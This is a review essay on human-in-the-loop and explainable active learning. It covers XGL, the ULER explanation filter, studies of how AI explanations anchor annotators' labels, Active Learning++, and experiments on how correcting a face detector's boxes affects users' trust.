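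Labelling a random sample is an easier way to get a fair impression of the model. Twenty random messages would include four sarcastic ones on average, and would miss them all only about 1% of the time. But a small random sample can miss rarer errors, and training on randomly chosen examples is slow. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* describes simulations of a labelling interface in which the choice of sampling strategy involved a trade-off between improving the classifier and estimating its performance without bias.

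### Letting the person choose the examples

In active learning the machine chooses which examples to ask about, whereas in human-initiated learning the person chooses which examples to supply. Human-initiated learning helps when one category is rare. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) studies such a case, in which advertisers want to keep their advertisements off pages containing hate speech or pornography. If a classifier's training data includes no such pages, it may classify one confidently and wrongly, so active learning may never select that page for labeling, but a person can find one with a search engine.

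One example from a person can save the program many questions. Suppose a rare category occupies a stretch of length 0.001 somewhere on a line from 0 to 1. Finding it by asking for labels takes on the order of a thousand questions. Once a person supplies one example from inside it, the program can locate each end in about ten questions by repeated halving.

In this approach, known as guided learning, people know which category to look for but not what the classifier has already learned, so they may keep supplying examples it would have got right anyway. XGL adds a global explanation to guide the search:

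1. Fit the classifier to the labelled examples.
2. Fit a small decision tree or set of rules to the classifier's predictions. The fitting balances agreement with the classifier against the length of the summary.
3. Show the person each rule together with the items it covers.
4. Ask for a mistake. The person can scan the items under each rule, or pick a rule that looks wrong and find or write a counterexample.
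5. Add the mistake, correctly labelled, to the training data and return to step 1.

For the customer messages, one rule might be "if the message contains 'great' and 'thanks', it is praise". Someone who knows how customers write would doubt this rule, look through the messages it covers and find a sarcastic one. From a set of hepatitis records, the program produced the rule that patients aged 38.5 to 48.5 with an alkaline phosphate reading above 73 will die. A doctor can judge that rule without looking at individual patients. Popordanoska and colleagues point out that adding a global explanation to ordinary active learning would not be enough, because the program would still choose the queries.

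Local and global explanations suit different corrections. Teso and colleagues note that changing one clause of a rule affects many items at once, in ways that are fairly easy to predict. However, rules generally refer to the original input features, which works for ages and blood readings but not for pixels. XGL also collects labelled mistakes rather than corrections to the model's reasons, so its user can't strike out an irrelevant word as CAIPI's user can. If every atheism message in the pool has the header word "Posting", a rule based on that word makes no mistakes there, and the XGL user has nothing to supply unless they write a message without the header.

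### What the theory guarantees

The theoretical case for XGL comes from machine teaching, the study of how a teacher who already knows the right classifier can convey it with as few labelled examples as possible. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) considered teachers who do not know how the learner works in *Teaching a black-box learner*. They proved that if such a teacher cannot interact with the learner, it can do no better than supplying random examples. A teacher that sees the learner's current predictions can get close to the smallest possible set of examples.

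An XGL user sees only a summary g of the current classifier h. Let h* be the correct classifier and g* its summary, and let L be the share of items on which two classifiers disagree. Then

L(h, h*) ≤ L(h, g) + L(g, g*) + L(g*, h*) ≤ L(g, g*) + 2ρ

where ρ is the largest possible disagreement between a classifier and its summary. An ideal teacher can reduce L(g, g*) to zero by supplying examples, but nothing the teacher does removes the 2ρ. If a summary can misrepresent its classifier on 10% of the items, the guarantee allows a final error rate of 20%.

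Popordanoska and colleagues also bound the expected number of examples by

(1 + n · log₂ 2N) · ln(M/δ)

Here n is the size of the smallest set that would teach g*, N is the number of items, M is the number of possible summaries and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With n = 5, N = 1,000, M = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 940 examples, nearly the whole pool. Raising N to a million increases it only to about 1,780. The bound therefore shows how the requirement grows, but it does not guarantee that a person with a modest pool will need few examples.

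The teacher in the proof also differs from a person because it knows g*, compares g* with g on every item without error, and labels its examples according to g* rather than the truth.

### What the experiments measured

In both papers, a program simulated the user, and the researchers retrained a real classifier after every example. One dataset, which fits their objection exactly, has 100 red points in 25 small clusters on a grid, with 941 blue points scattered between them. Training starts with five labelled points, so the classifier confidently labels most of the red clusters blue. After 140 queries, uncertainty sampling had found only a few red clusters, while XGL had found most of them.

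The follow-up paper added 15 public datasets, including medical, credit and banknote records. The researchers made a second version of each dataset with deliberate errors by grouping the items into 100 clusters, reversing the labels in ten clusters and giving the reversed items 25 times the usual weight. Each run added 100 examples, one at a time.

The table compares XGL with three other ways of choosing examples. The simulated version of guided learning drew random examples equally from both categories. The first three columns give the F1 score averaged over the run and, for the public datasets, also averaged over all 15 datasets. The last two columns give the F1 score on the items shown minus this average, so here a positive number means the classifier looks better than it is.

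| Method | F1, grid | F1, public datasets | F1, planted errors | Apparent minus true F1, grid | Apparent minus true F1, public datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.69 | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| Uncertain and typical items | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.68 | +0.30 | −0.09 |
| Guided learning | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.66 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| XGL | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.69 | −0.69 | −0.48 |

XGL led by a large margin on the grid but not on the public datasets. Its F1 score was higher than uncertainty sampling's on seven of the original datasets, lower on seven and equal on one. With planted errors, it was higher on seven, lower on five and equal on three. On one set of speech sounds, XGL scored 0.63 and uncertainty sampling scored 0.71, although Popordanoska and colleagues write that XGL matched or beat every competitor on all the datasets.

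Narrative bias also depended on the data. On 12 of the 15 original datasets, uncertainty sampling made the classifier look worse than it was, as expected of a method that picks difficult items. With planted errors, it made the classifier look better than it was on all 15. The size of that effect is hard to interpret because the reported values reach 9.92, although two F1 scores cannot differ by more than 1. The extra weight on the planted errors presumably inflated the values.

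XGL's strongly negative values follow from the design of the simulation. The simulated user supplied a known mistake whenever one remained, so the score on the items shown was zero and the gap was minus the true score. On seven of the original datasets, the gap equals minus the true score exactly. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that for XGL a low value only means that the summary helps to find serious mistakes. Someone who judged the classifier only by the items shown would think it useless. A real user would also see the rules, but the experiments did not measure what people conclude from them. Guided learning, which gives no explanation, came closest to a gap of zero.

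The simulated users were also unrealistically good at finding errors. To imitate inattention, the researchers reduced how often the simulated user chose the worst rule, from about 90% of the time to less than half. This reduction barely lowered the F1 score on two of the three datasets they highlight, and raised it on the third. But even the least attentive simulated user found a real mistake and gave it the correct label, moving on to another rule if the first covered no mistakes. It never misread a rule or mistook a correct prediction for an error.

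### The cost of searching

A summary short enough to read omits some of the classifier's behavior. The decision trees usually reproduced the classifier's predictions with an F1 score above 0.8, but they could still miss a small group of errors. Even when a rule describes the predictions accurately, the person must know enough about the subject to see that they are wrong. In the example, the rule about "great" and "thanks" is correct for many sincere messages, so someone who does not think of sarcasm may accept it.

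There are usually between 5 and 30 rules, which is manageable compared with hundreds or thousands of items. But the rules change after every update, so the person has to read them again. Popordanoska and colleagues accept that XGL demands more attention than labelling, but consider it worthwhile where overestimating a bad model would have serious consequences. They suggest starting with coarse rules that people can refine where something looks suspicious, or showing only the regions where errors do the most harm.

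They also propose mixing the two approaches, with the program asking the questions most of the time and switching to XGL at intervals, on request, or when new labels have little effect on the model. The last trigger would work for the customer messages, where labels stop changing the predictions much after the second round. It would also fire when the model really is good, but then the only harm would be one unnecessary search. The experiments did not test a mixed system.

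### Withholding explanations that people would reject

XGL tries to show people the model's faults, whereas a more recent filter called ULER hides the model's weakest explanations. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues introduced ULER in *Learning to Reject Low-Quality Explanations via User Feedback* (July 2025). It scores each explanation before anyone sees it. If the score falls below a threshold, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and leaves the decision to a person.

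People train the filter by rating each explanation as good or bad overall and marking the features whose importance looks wrong. ULER then makes extra training examples by adding random noise to parts of each explanation. It changes only the features people accepted in a bad explanation, since the faulty ones still make it bad, and only the features they marked as wrong in a good one. Each copy keeps the original rating, much as CAIPI's counterexamples keep the original label. An ordinary classifier learns to tell good explanations from bad ones, and the operator sets the threshold, for example based on how many cases people have time to handle.

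Stradiotti and colleagues tested the filter on a model that estimates a soccer shot's chance of becoming a goal. They trained the model on 21,337 shots from the top English, Spanish, German and French leagues and explained its predictions for 1,050 shots from Italy. Each explanation used arrows to show how five features, such as the distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position, raised or lowered the estimate. The researchers recruited 175 people who play and watch soccer. Each person rated 30 explanations on a five-point scale, so every explanation received five ratings. Removing careless raters left 149 people.

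The measure of success is the chance that the filter scores a random good explanation above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. ULER reached 0.63, compared with 0.51 for a filter adapted from an existing method of predicting human ratings. With simulated ratings on eight other datasets, ULER had scored between 0.75 and 0.93. Stradiotti and colleagues attribute the drop to disagreement among raters. But they had already discarded the explanations that raters disagreed on most, leaving 718 of the 1,050, so the filter would probably do worse on the full set. The ratings came from real people, but they trained only the filter and left the soccer model unchanged.

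In a training loop, such a filter could protect labels but prevent corrections to explanations. A person who labels a withheld item without seeing the prediction or its explanation cannot be anchored by either. But if the filter withholds a correct prediction because its explanation highlights "Posting", nobody strikes the word out, and the classifier continues to rely on it.

Withholding explanations can also create narrative bias. Suppose 30 of 100 explanations are bad and the filter withholds 25, of which 15 are bad. The person then finds fault with 15 of the remaining 75, or 20% rather than 30%, and thinks better of the model than someone who saw all 100. The filter is least likely to withhold a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction, because people rate plausible explanations highly. Those explanations are the most likely to lead a labeller to accept an error. Stradiotti and colleagues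 acknowledge that the filter improves the accuracy of the accepted predictions only marginally.

A loop could instead use the same scores to send the lowest-scoring explanations to the people who correct them. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest that future work could use the filter's score as a training penalty, so that a model with a confounder learns to give better explanations. But the penalty might also teach the model to produce explanations people like without changing what it relies on, as happened with some of the saliency-map penalties.

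A filter can also target people's performance instead of their ratings of explanations. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) did this for question answering, using feedback to train a model to choose which explanation to show for each question. A labelling loop could similarly show whichever explanation leads to the most accurate labels, but this requires some items whose correct labels are already known.

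## Explainable active learning: what explanations do to the labels people give

Most of the experiments on CAIPI and XGL used simulated users to supply the labels, so they could not show whether explanations make people's labels better or worse. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) had people label items for a classifier that retrained after every answer. One group saw only the item, a second also saw the classifier's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. The second group was needed because a prediction alone can influence people.

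### The experiment

Participants read profiles from a US census dataset, with details such as age, education and occupation, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. Ghai and colleagues recruited 37 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded one who failed both attention checks, which left 12 in each group. Everyone first practiced on 20 profiles, seeing the right answer after each, and could consult a sheet showing how often people of a given age or occupation earned more than $80,000.

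Each participant then taught two classifiers, in random order. The early classifier had learned from two labelled profiles and was 50% to 55% accurate. The late classifier had learned from 200 more profiles, which a program had labelled correctly, and by then further labels hardly improved it. For each classifier, the participant labelled 20 profiles, chosen one at a time by uncertainty sampling.

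The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature value xⱼ by a learned coefficient wⱼ, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

A feature's importance for one profile is the product wⱼxⱼ. The explanation showed the five features with the largest products as bars, green for those that pointed towards a high income and red for those that pointed away from it. An orange bar labelled "base chance" showed the constant b, which was strongly negative because most people in the data earn less than $80,000.

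In this invented example, all other features contribute nothing.

| Feature | Value × coefficient | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation: executive | 1 × 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Education (scaled) | 1.2 × 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Age (scaled) | 0.5 × 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Weekly hours (scaled) | 0.5 × 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Marital status: divorced | 1 × −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Base chance | | −1.8 |
| Total | | −0.4 |

A total of −0.4 gives a 40% probability of a high income, so the classifier predicts "less than $80,000" even though four of the five features count toward a high income. Uncertainty sampling tends to select borderline profiles like this one.

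### Effects on the labels and the classifier

The table gives the averages for each group. Each percentage for labels is based on 240 labels, 20 from each of 12 people.

| | Item only | Item and prediction | Item, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early classifier** | | | |
| Accuracy after 20 labels | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Change in accuracy, in points | +13.7 | +11.7 | +11.8 |
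| Labels that matched the prediction | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Correct labels | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| **Late classifier** | | | |
| Accuracy after 20 labels | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.3% |
| Change in accuracy, in points | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Labels that matched the prediction | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Correct labels | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |

The classifiers' improvement did not differ significantly between groups. However, the late classifier had already learned from 202 correct labels and had stopped improving, so 20 bad ones could not have hurt it much. The early classifiers are the better test, but with only 12 per group, a difference of two points could easily be due to chance.

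Groups that were shown more information agreed with the classifier more often. The first group never saw the predictions, so its agreement with the classifier was coincidental. Showing the prediction raised agreement by 3.3 points with the early classifier and 7.9 with the late one. Adding the explanation raised it by another 4.6 and 4.2 points, respectively.

The same figures show whether people accepted more errors than they corrected. Labels that match the prediction consist of accepted right predictions and accepted errors, while correct labels consist of accepted right predictions and corrected errors. Subtracting the number of correct labels from the number of matching labels therefore gives accepted errors minus corrected errors. For the late classifier, the item-only group corrected 15 more errors than it accepted, and the group that saw predictions corrected 7 more. The group that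 also saw explanations accepted 12 more errors than it corrected. For the early classifier, the three groups corrected 28, 9 and 1 more errors than they accepted, in the same order. Anchoring would produce this pattern, although the groups may have seen different numbers of errors.

Labelling also became harder as the classifier improved, because uncertainty sampling had used up the easier profiles. The share of correct labels fell to between 54% and 59%, not far above guessing. One of the researchers, who knew the data well, labelled only 75% of the early profiles correctly.

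### Who benefited from explanations

Ghai and colleagues found that, compared with seeing only the prediction, explanations helped people who had done well on the practice profiles label more accurately, but made those who had done poorly less accurate. The second group was also more likely to be wrong when they agreed with the classifier. The researchers had expected explanations to help most where people knew little about the task. People can use the bars to spot a bad prediction if they know that occupation matters more than marital status. Otherwise, they may take the bars as evidence for the prediction.

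This explanation is plausible, but 36 people are too few to establish it. Splitting each group by practice score leaves about six people in each half. The analysis also tested many interactions, which makes a false positive more likely. For each outcome, Ghai and colleagues began with interactions between the three study groups and four other variables (the stage and three personal characteristics), then removed those that were not significant. That makes eight interaction terms. If the eight tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 34%. The interaction with practice score had a p-value of 0.03 for correct labels and 0.05 for wrong agreement.

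The overall anchoring effect is uncertain too. For the early classifier, the explanation raised agreement by 4.6 points over the prediction alone. With 240 labels per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +13 points. The true interval is wider because labels from the same person tend to be similar. The study justifies looking for anchoring in larger samples, but it does not establish how strong the effect is.

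### Larger studies of anchoring

Later experiments give strong evidence that predictions alone can anchor labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* describes a preregistered experiment in which 410 people gave over 7,000 annotations. Suggestions from a language model, shown without explanations, strongly shifted the labels towards the model's choices. When the researchers scored the model against these labels, its measured performance rose. A training loop that builds its test set this way could therefore hide the damage from anchoring.

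*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest larger test of explanations. It asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Each participant labelled 20 responses under each of five conditions. The AI's labels and explanations came from a version of GPT-4, and the researchers arranged for its label to be wrong on four of the 20. The study used real people but did not train a model on their answers.

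| What people saw | Tutors wrong when the AI was wrong | Crowdworkers wrong when the AI was wrong | Tutors wrong when the AI was right | Crowdworkers wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI label | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Label and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Label and highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
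| Label, reasons and highlights | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

People got about half of these items wrong without any AI (first row), so following a bad label explains only part of the errors in the other rows. The label alone added 14 points for tutors and 22 for crowdworkers. Written reasons added another 9 and 4, so the label had the larger average effect in both groups. In Ghai's experiment, the prediction had a larger effect than the explanation only with the late classifier.

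Written reasons significantly increased acceptance of both wrong and right labels, while highlighted words had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, and both made people slower. Applying the label-error formula to the averages for written reasons gives a break-even AI error rate of about 36% for tutors and 31% for crowdworkers, above which written reasons cause more label errors than they prevent. The AI was wrong on 20% of the items in this study, but uncertainty sampling can easily raise the error rate above those levels.

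When the study showed participants only the AI's label, tutors accepted fewer wrong labels than crowdworkers but also rejected more right ones. When written reasons accompanied the label, the two groups no longer differed significantly. This comparison is a limited test of task knowledge because the tutors were no more accurate than the crowdworkers without AI (69.6% compared with 71.4%). The tutors had more experience but did not show greater skill at the task, which is what Ghai and colleagues measured, so Ghai and colleagues' result still needs a proper replication.

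Longer explanations may lead people to change more of their labels. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, had 124 crowdworkers classify news extracts as politically left, centre or right. Participants answered once on their own, then again after seeing a GPT-4o label with either one sentence of explanation or three points. They changed 7.5% of their answers after the short version and 19.9% after the long one. The GPT-4o label differed between versions for eight of the 60 articles, but the effect remained when those were excluded.

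The reference label for each article was its publisher's usual political leaning, which the model's label matched only 49% of the time. When the two matched, participants' agreement with the reference rose from 68% to 76%, and when they did not, it fell from 26% to 18%. These changes cancelled out, leaving overall agreement at 47%, but participants' confidence rose by the same amount in both cases. The reference labels are debatable, since a conservative newspaper can publish a neutral article. No group saw a label without an explanation, and no model learned from the answers.

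One remedy Ghai proposes for anchoring is to have people judge for themselves before they see an explanation. Wang's participants did this, yet those who initially disagreed with the model and then saw the long explanation switched to the model's label in 32 of 76 answers. A first answer is still useful in a training loop, because the system can store it and compare it with the revised one.

Not every study finds that explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong label. Megagon's *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* summarises a 2024 experiment in which wrong labels from a language model lowered people's accuracy, but adding the model's explanation made no further difference on those items. In *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), annotators did worse on texts whose highlighting was deliberately mislabelled.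 But the researchers had not matched those texts for difficulty, and a comparison with the ordinary highlighting showed no clear drop.

The best evidence against a general anchoring effect is in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. A language model's explanation helped people both to reject the AI's wrong answers and to accept its correct ones. With the explanation, they recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its prediction, and agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers, compared with 62.5%.

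The task may explain the difference. Readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself, but when a bar shows that marriage raises a person's predicted income, nothing in the profile shows whether the classifier gives marriage the right weight. Written reasons can also mislead people, as the tutoring result showed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) likewise found that raters of language-model answers over-relied on wrong judgements that came with evidence and reasoning.

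### Trust, satisfaction and workload

After teaching each classifier, participants in Ghai's study rated how much they would trust it in use, how satisfying the work was and how demanding they found it. Ghai's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), includes the study and gives these averages on scales from 1 to 5.

| | Item only | Item and prediction | Item, prediction and explanation |
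|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the early classifier | 3.14 | 3.83 | 2.42 |
| Trust in the late classifier | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.99 |
| Satisfaction, early and late | 4.23 and 4.18 | 3.69 and 3.63 | 3.31 and 3.35 |
| Workload, early and late | 2.08 and 2.25 | 2.71 and 2.67 | 3.00 and 3.14 |

People who saw explanations trusted the late classifier more than the early one, which was appropriate because the late one was better. People who saw only predictions did the opposite, perhaps because uncertainty sampling kept showing them difficult cases. Explanations mainly made people more sceptical of the early classifier. They did not produce unusually high trust in the late one, since the group that saw neither predictions nor explanations gave it almost the same rating.

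Better-calibrated trust could help a labeller decide when a classifier is ready to use, although the experiment did not ask anyone to make that decision. Better calibration also did not prevent anchoring. People in the explanation group gave the early classifier the lowest trust rating but still agreed with its predictions most often, so a labeller can doubt a classifier as a whole and still be swayed by its explanation for a particular profile.

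The effects also seemed to depend on experience with AI. People with no knowledge of AI trusted the classifier very highly when they saw no predictions or explanations, and explanations lowered that trust. Explanations raised workload only for people who knew something about AI, possibly because they examined the bars more carefully. But only 11 of the 36 participants reported no knowledge of AI, which is fewer than four per group on average.

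Ghai and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Explanations lowered satisfaction only among people who scored low on it. Those people also found the work more demanding than high scorers did, except when they saw a prediction without an explanation and only had to accept or reject it. The researchers suggest that this simpler interface may suit low scorers better.

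A larger experiment casts doubt on using need for cognition to decide who should see explanations. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to decide on loan applications and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with high and low need for cognition. Explanations based on feature importance did not improve accuracy over the other conditions. Explanations of what would have changed the decision did, although people found them harder to understand. These results give little reason to choose an interface by personality, though they do not directly contradict Ghai's result about satisfaction. Attitudes to AI may matter more. Beck and colleagues found that annotators who liked AI less left fewer wrong suggestions uncorrected and were more accurate.

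Explanations do not always feel like extra work. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), a small group of annotators said that a language model's labels and explanations made it much easier to identify the moral arguments in posts about vaccination. These explanations discussed the text the annotators had to interpret, whereas Ghai's bars gave annotators a second thing to interpret. However, the annotators in the 2025 study were describing how easy the task felt, and anchoring can also make a task feel easier.

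### What people wanted to tell the classifier

Participants in the explanation group could also rate each explanation and comment on it. They left 258 comments on 480 predictions. The classifier learned only from the labels, so the comments did not affect it. They are useful because they show what people choose to say when the interface does not limit them to one kind of correction.

| Kind of comment | Number |
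|---|---|
| No usable content, such as simply agreeing | 116 |
| Give a feature more or less weight | 81 |
| Remove a feature, add one or reverse its direction | 28 |
| Rank or compare several features | 12 |
| Consider how features combine | 10 |
| Question how the bars lead to the prediction | 6 |
| Remark on how the explanation has changed | 5 |

More than half of the usable comments concerned weights. In the earlier study by Stumpf and colleagues, only 12% of suggestions about an email classifier concerned weights, and most were requests to use different words. The display probably accounts for much of the difference, since people who see bars of different lengths are likely to comment on length. Only one of Ghai's participants suggested adding a feature that the explanation did not show. People who saw predictions without explanations mostly wrote about occupation, whatever the classifier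 had relied on, so the bars drew attention to a wider range of features.

The comments were rarely precise enough to enter directly into a model. In a typical one, a participant asked for marital status to count "somewhat less", and the median comment on weights mentioned only one feature. Some participants made the same request on several profiles in a row. Ghai and colleagues infer that these participants had a target range in mind, but they may also have repeated themselves because their earlier requests had not changed the classifier. An interface that applied each change and showed the result, as EluciDebug does, would let people adjust a weight by trial and error.

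In other comments, participants asked for things that a simple weight cannot express. One wanted working hours to matter less for people in farming and fishing, which requires the classifier to treat hours differently depending on occupation. Another complained that the prediction was low although everything pointed to a high income. As in the worked example, the negative base chance had outweighed the other bars, so the participant needed a clearer explanation rather than a different model.

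CAIPI accepts only one of these kinds of correction, marking a feature as irrelevant. Even if all 28 comments in the second group of usable ones had asked to remove a feature, they would have made up only about 20% of the 142 comments. An interface designed around CAIPI would have no direct way to record most of what these participants said.

### Ratings as a second signal

Participants rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of wrong ones. The labels already contain much of this information, because people tend to reject predictions whose explanations look bad. A rating adds information when it distinguishes between two predictions that received the same response.

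When people rejected a prediction, their ratings of its explanation seemed to indicate whether the prediction was in fact correct. Explanations of correct predictions got higher ratings than explanations of wrong ones, particularly with the late-stage classifier. The evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.10 for the overall difference and 0.07 for its interaction with the classifier's stage. A person might disagree with a prediction but find the reasons for it sensible, and a rating can record that doubt when the label doesn't. Ghai and colleagues suggest using algorithms that accept uncertain labels. If someone rejects "less than $80,000" but rates its explanation highly, the system could record, say, a 70% probability of a high income instead of a certain label.

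When people accepted a prediction, their ratings did not distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. Ghai and colleagues conclude that people may be less inclined to accept a prediction but fault its explanation than to reject a prediction but credit its explanation. CAIPI depends on people doing the first, because it collects corrections when a prediction is right for the wrong reasons. The study did not identify which correct predictions rested on bad reasons, so there is no way to tell from it how many such cases people missed.

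Several things could explain why people would seldom give this response. Someone who already agrees with the answer has little reason to examine the argument for it. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which most people who saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two. The income data also contained nothing as obviously irrelevant as the word "Posting" in a message about religion. With several plausible features shown, a participant could nearly always find one that supported the prediction. Designers who need these corrections could ask people about the features separately, before asking whether the prediction is right.

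### Active Learning++

The comments led to a new algorithm, described in *Active Learning++* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020), that uses people's reasons to choose the next question. The annotator labels an item and ranks its features by their importance to that label. The ranking does not change the classifier's weights, so a bad ranking may waste a question but does not add a false rule to the classifier.

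The algorithm builds on query by committee, a form of active learning that trains several models and asks about the item on which their predictions differ most. Here the committee had ten logistic regressions, each trained on a different random sample of the first ten labelled items. Active Learning++ gives more influence to committee members whose reasons resemble the annotator's:

1. Compute each committee member's feature importance for the item and turn it into a ranking.
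2. Compare that ranking with the annotator's.
3. Give members with more similar rankings more weight when measuring disagreement.
4. Ask about the item with the greatest weighted disagreement.

The comparison uses Kendall's tau, which is the number of feature pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the annotator ranks occupation first, then education, age and marital status. A committee member that swaps education and age agrees on five of the six pairs and scores (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. One that moves marital status to the top but keeps the rest in order agrees on three pairs and scores (3 − 3)/6 = 0. The first member therefore has more weight in choosing the next profile.

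Ghai and colleagues tested Active Learning++ on the census income data with a simulated annotator and real retraining. The annotator, a logistic regression trained on the full training set, supplied both the labels and the rankings. Over 125 questions, averaged across ten runs, Active Learning++ had a mean F1 score of 0.594, compared with 0.568 for ordinary query by committee. It reached a score of 0.54 after 11.8 questions on average, while the ordinary method needed 25.9.

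The simulation favoured the algorithm. The simulated annotator was the same type of model as the committee members, so its rankings fitted theirs unusually well, and it ranked every feature consistently. Real participants mostly commented on one feature at a time, and only 12 of their 142 usable comments compared or ranked several. The researchers planned to simulate annotators who rank only the top few features, which would be closer to what people volunteered.

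The number of questions also doesn't measure the work of ranking. Active Learning++ needed fewer than half as many questions to reach the target, but each one required a ranking of features as well as a label. On these figures, it saves time only if labelling and ranking an item takes less than about 2.2 times as long as labelling alone. For a profile that someone can label in ten seconds, ranking all its features would have to take less than about 12 seconds.

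## Correcting boxes around faces: trust, the order of errors and the accuracy of corrections

Correcting a model's mistakes means looking at them closely, which may lower a person's opinion of the model even as the model improves. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested this with a simulated system that appeared to find faces in photographs and draw a box around each one. The researchers had placed all the boxes by hand, and participants' corrections did not affect the system. People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only judged whether each result was right.

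### The 2020 experiment

The 153 participants were crowdworkers who went through three rounds of 30 photographs. In each round, 20 photographs showed people and 10 showed things like animals or empty scenery. Over the 90 images, the system made 18 errors, either boxing something that was not a face or missing a face.

All participants judged each result as correct or incorrect. One group also fixed the errors by deleting false boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the group's corrections between rounds, and added a 45-second pause for the supposed update. They told the other group that its answers would go to the researchers at the end. Within each group, some people saw accuracy rise from 70% to 80% to 90%, some saw it fall from 90% to 70%, and some saw it stay at 80%.

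Earlier studies of human teams found that people trust a leader more if the leader considers their input and less if it is ignored. Honeycutt and colleagues therefore predicted that correcting boxes would raise trust in a system that improved and lower it in one that did not.

Instead, the people who corrected boxes reported less trust overall. The researchers measured trust by asking how much people agreed that the system was reliable, that its results were as good as a highly competent person's, and that it was easy to follow. Correcting boxes accounted for about 5% of the variation in these scores and 3.5% in accuracy estimates, so both effects were modest. Neither effect seemed to depend on whether accuracy rose or fell, but with only about 25 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

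Participants noticed when accuracy rose, and they rated the change in the system much more positively than those who saw no rise. Among those who corrected boxes, participants whose system improved agreed more strongly that it used their input correctly than those whose system stayed at 80%. Participants could therefore believe their corrections were working and still trust the system less than those who had made none.

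Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it more memorable. People can move on quickly from a box they agree with but have to spend time on one they disagree with. They may also have resented the extra work. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the two groups also differed in that only the people who edited boxes had heard that the system was learning from them.

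### The 2026 extension

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, July 2026) separated editing from the belief that the system was learning. Some people edited boxes and others only judged the results. The researchers told half of each group that the system would update between rounds, and the other half that their answers would be used for quality control. Accuracy stayed at 80% throughout, and all updates were again simulated.

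The analysis covered 107 people in four groups, but two of the groups came from the 2020 experiment, so the extension is only partly a new test. One of those two groups edited boxes and expected updates, and the other did neither. The table compares the effects of editing boxes in the two papers.

| Effect of editing boxes on | 2020, 153 people | 2026, 107 people |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Lower (p < 0.01) | No significant difference (reported p = 0.050) |
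| Trust | Lower (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Perceived change over the rounds | No significant difference | More negative (p < 0.05) |

The two papers agree on none of the three measures. In the extension, the only significant difference was that people who edited boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse. The test statistic for that result, F(1, 103) = 3.95, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0495. The statistic for estimated accuracy, 3.71, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057, slightly higher than the one reported. The two results are almost equally strong, so the fact that only one falls below 0.05 means little.

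According to the 2026 abstract, however, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. The evidence for this comes largely from the 2020 experiment, and the evidence about improvement comes entirely from it, since accuracy never changed in the extension. The newer results do not confirm the claim, but they do not refute it either, because a sample of 107 can easily miss a modest effect.

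Telling people that the system was learning made no detectable difference to any of the measures. This fits the idea that any loss of trust comes from the work of correcting errors rather than from disappointment with a system that fails to learn. However, the people who were told about the updates were only mildly convinced that the system used their feedback correctly, giving an average answer of 4.71 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral.

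### The same question with text

The 2026 paper also includes two experiments with text. A naive Bayes classifier, the same type as EluciDebug's, sorted passages from textbooks into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to each decision. The researchers built in noticeable faults by training the classifier on only the first 70% of each book, so its vocabulary lacked words that first appeared later, and by making it treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history.

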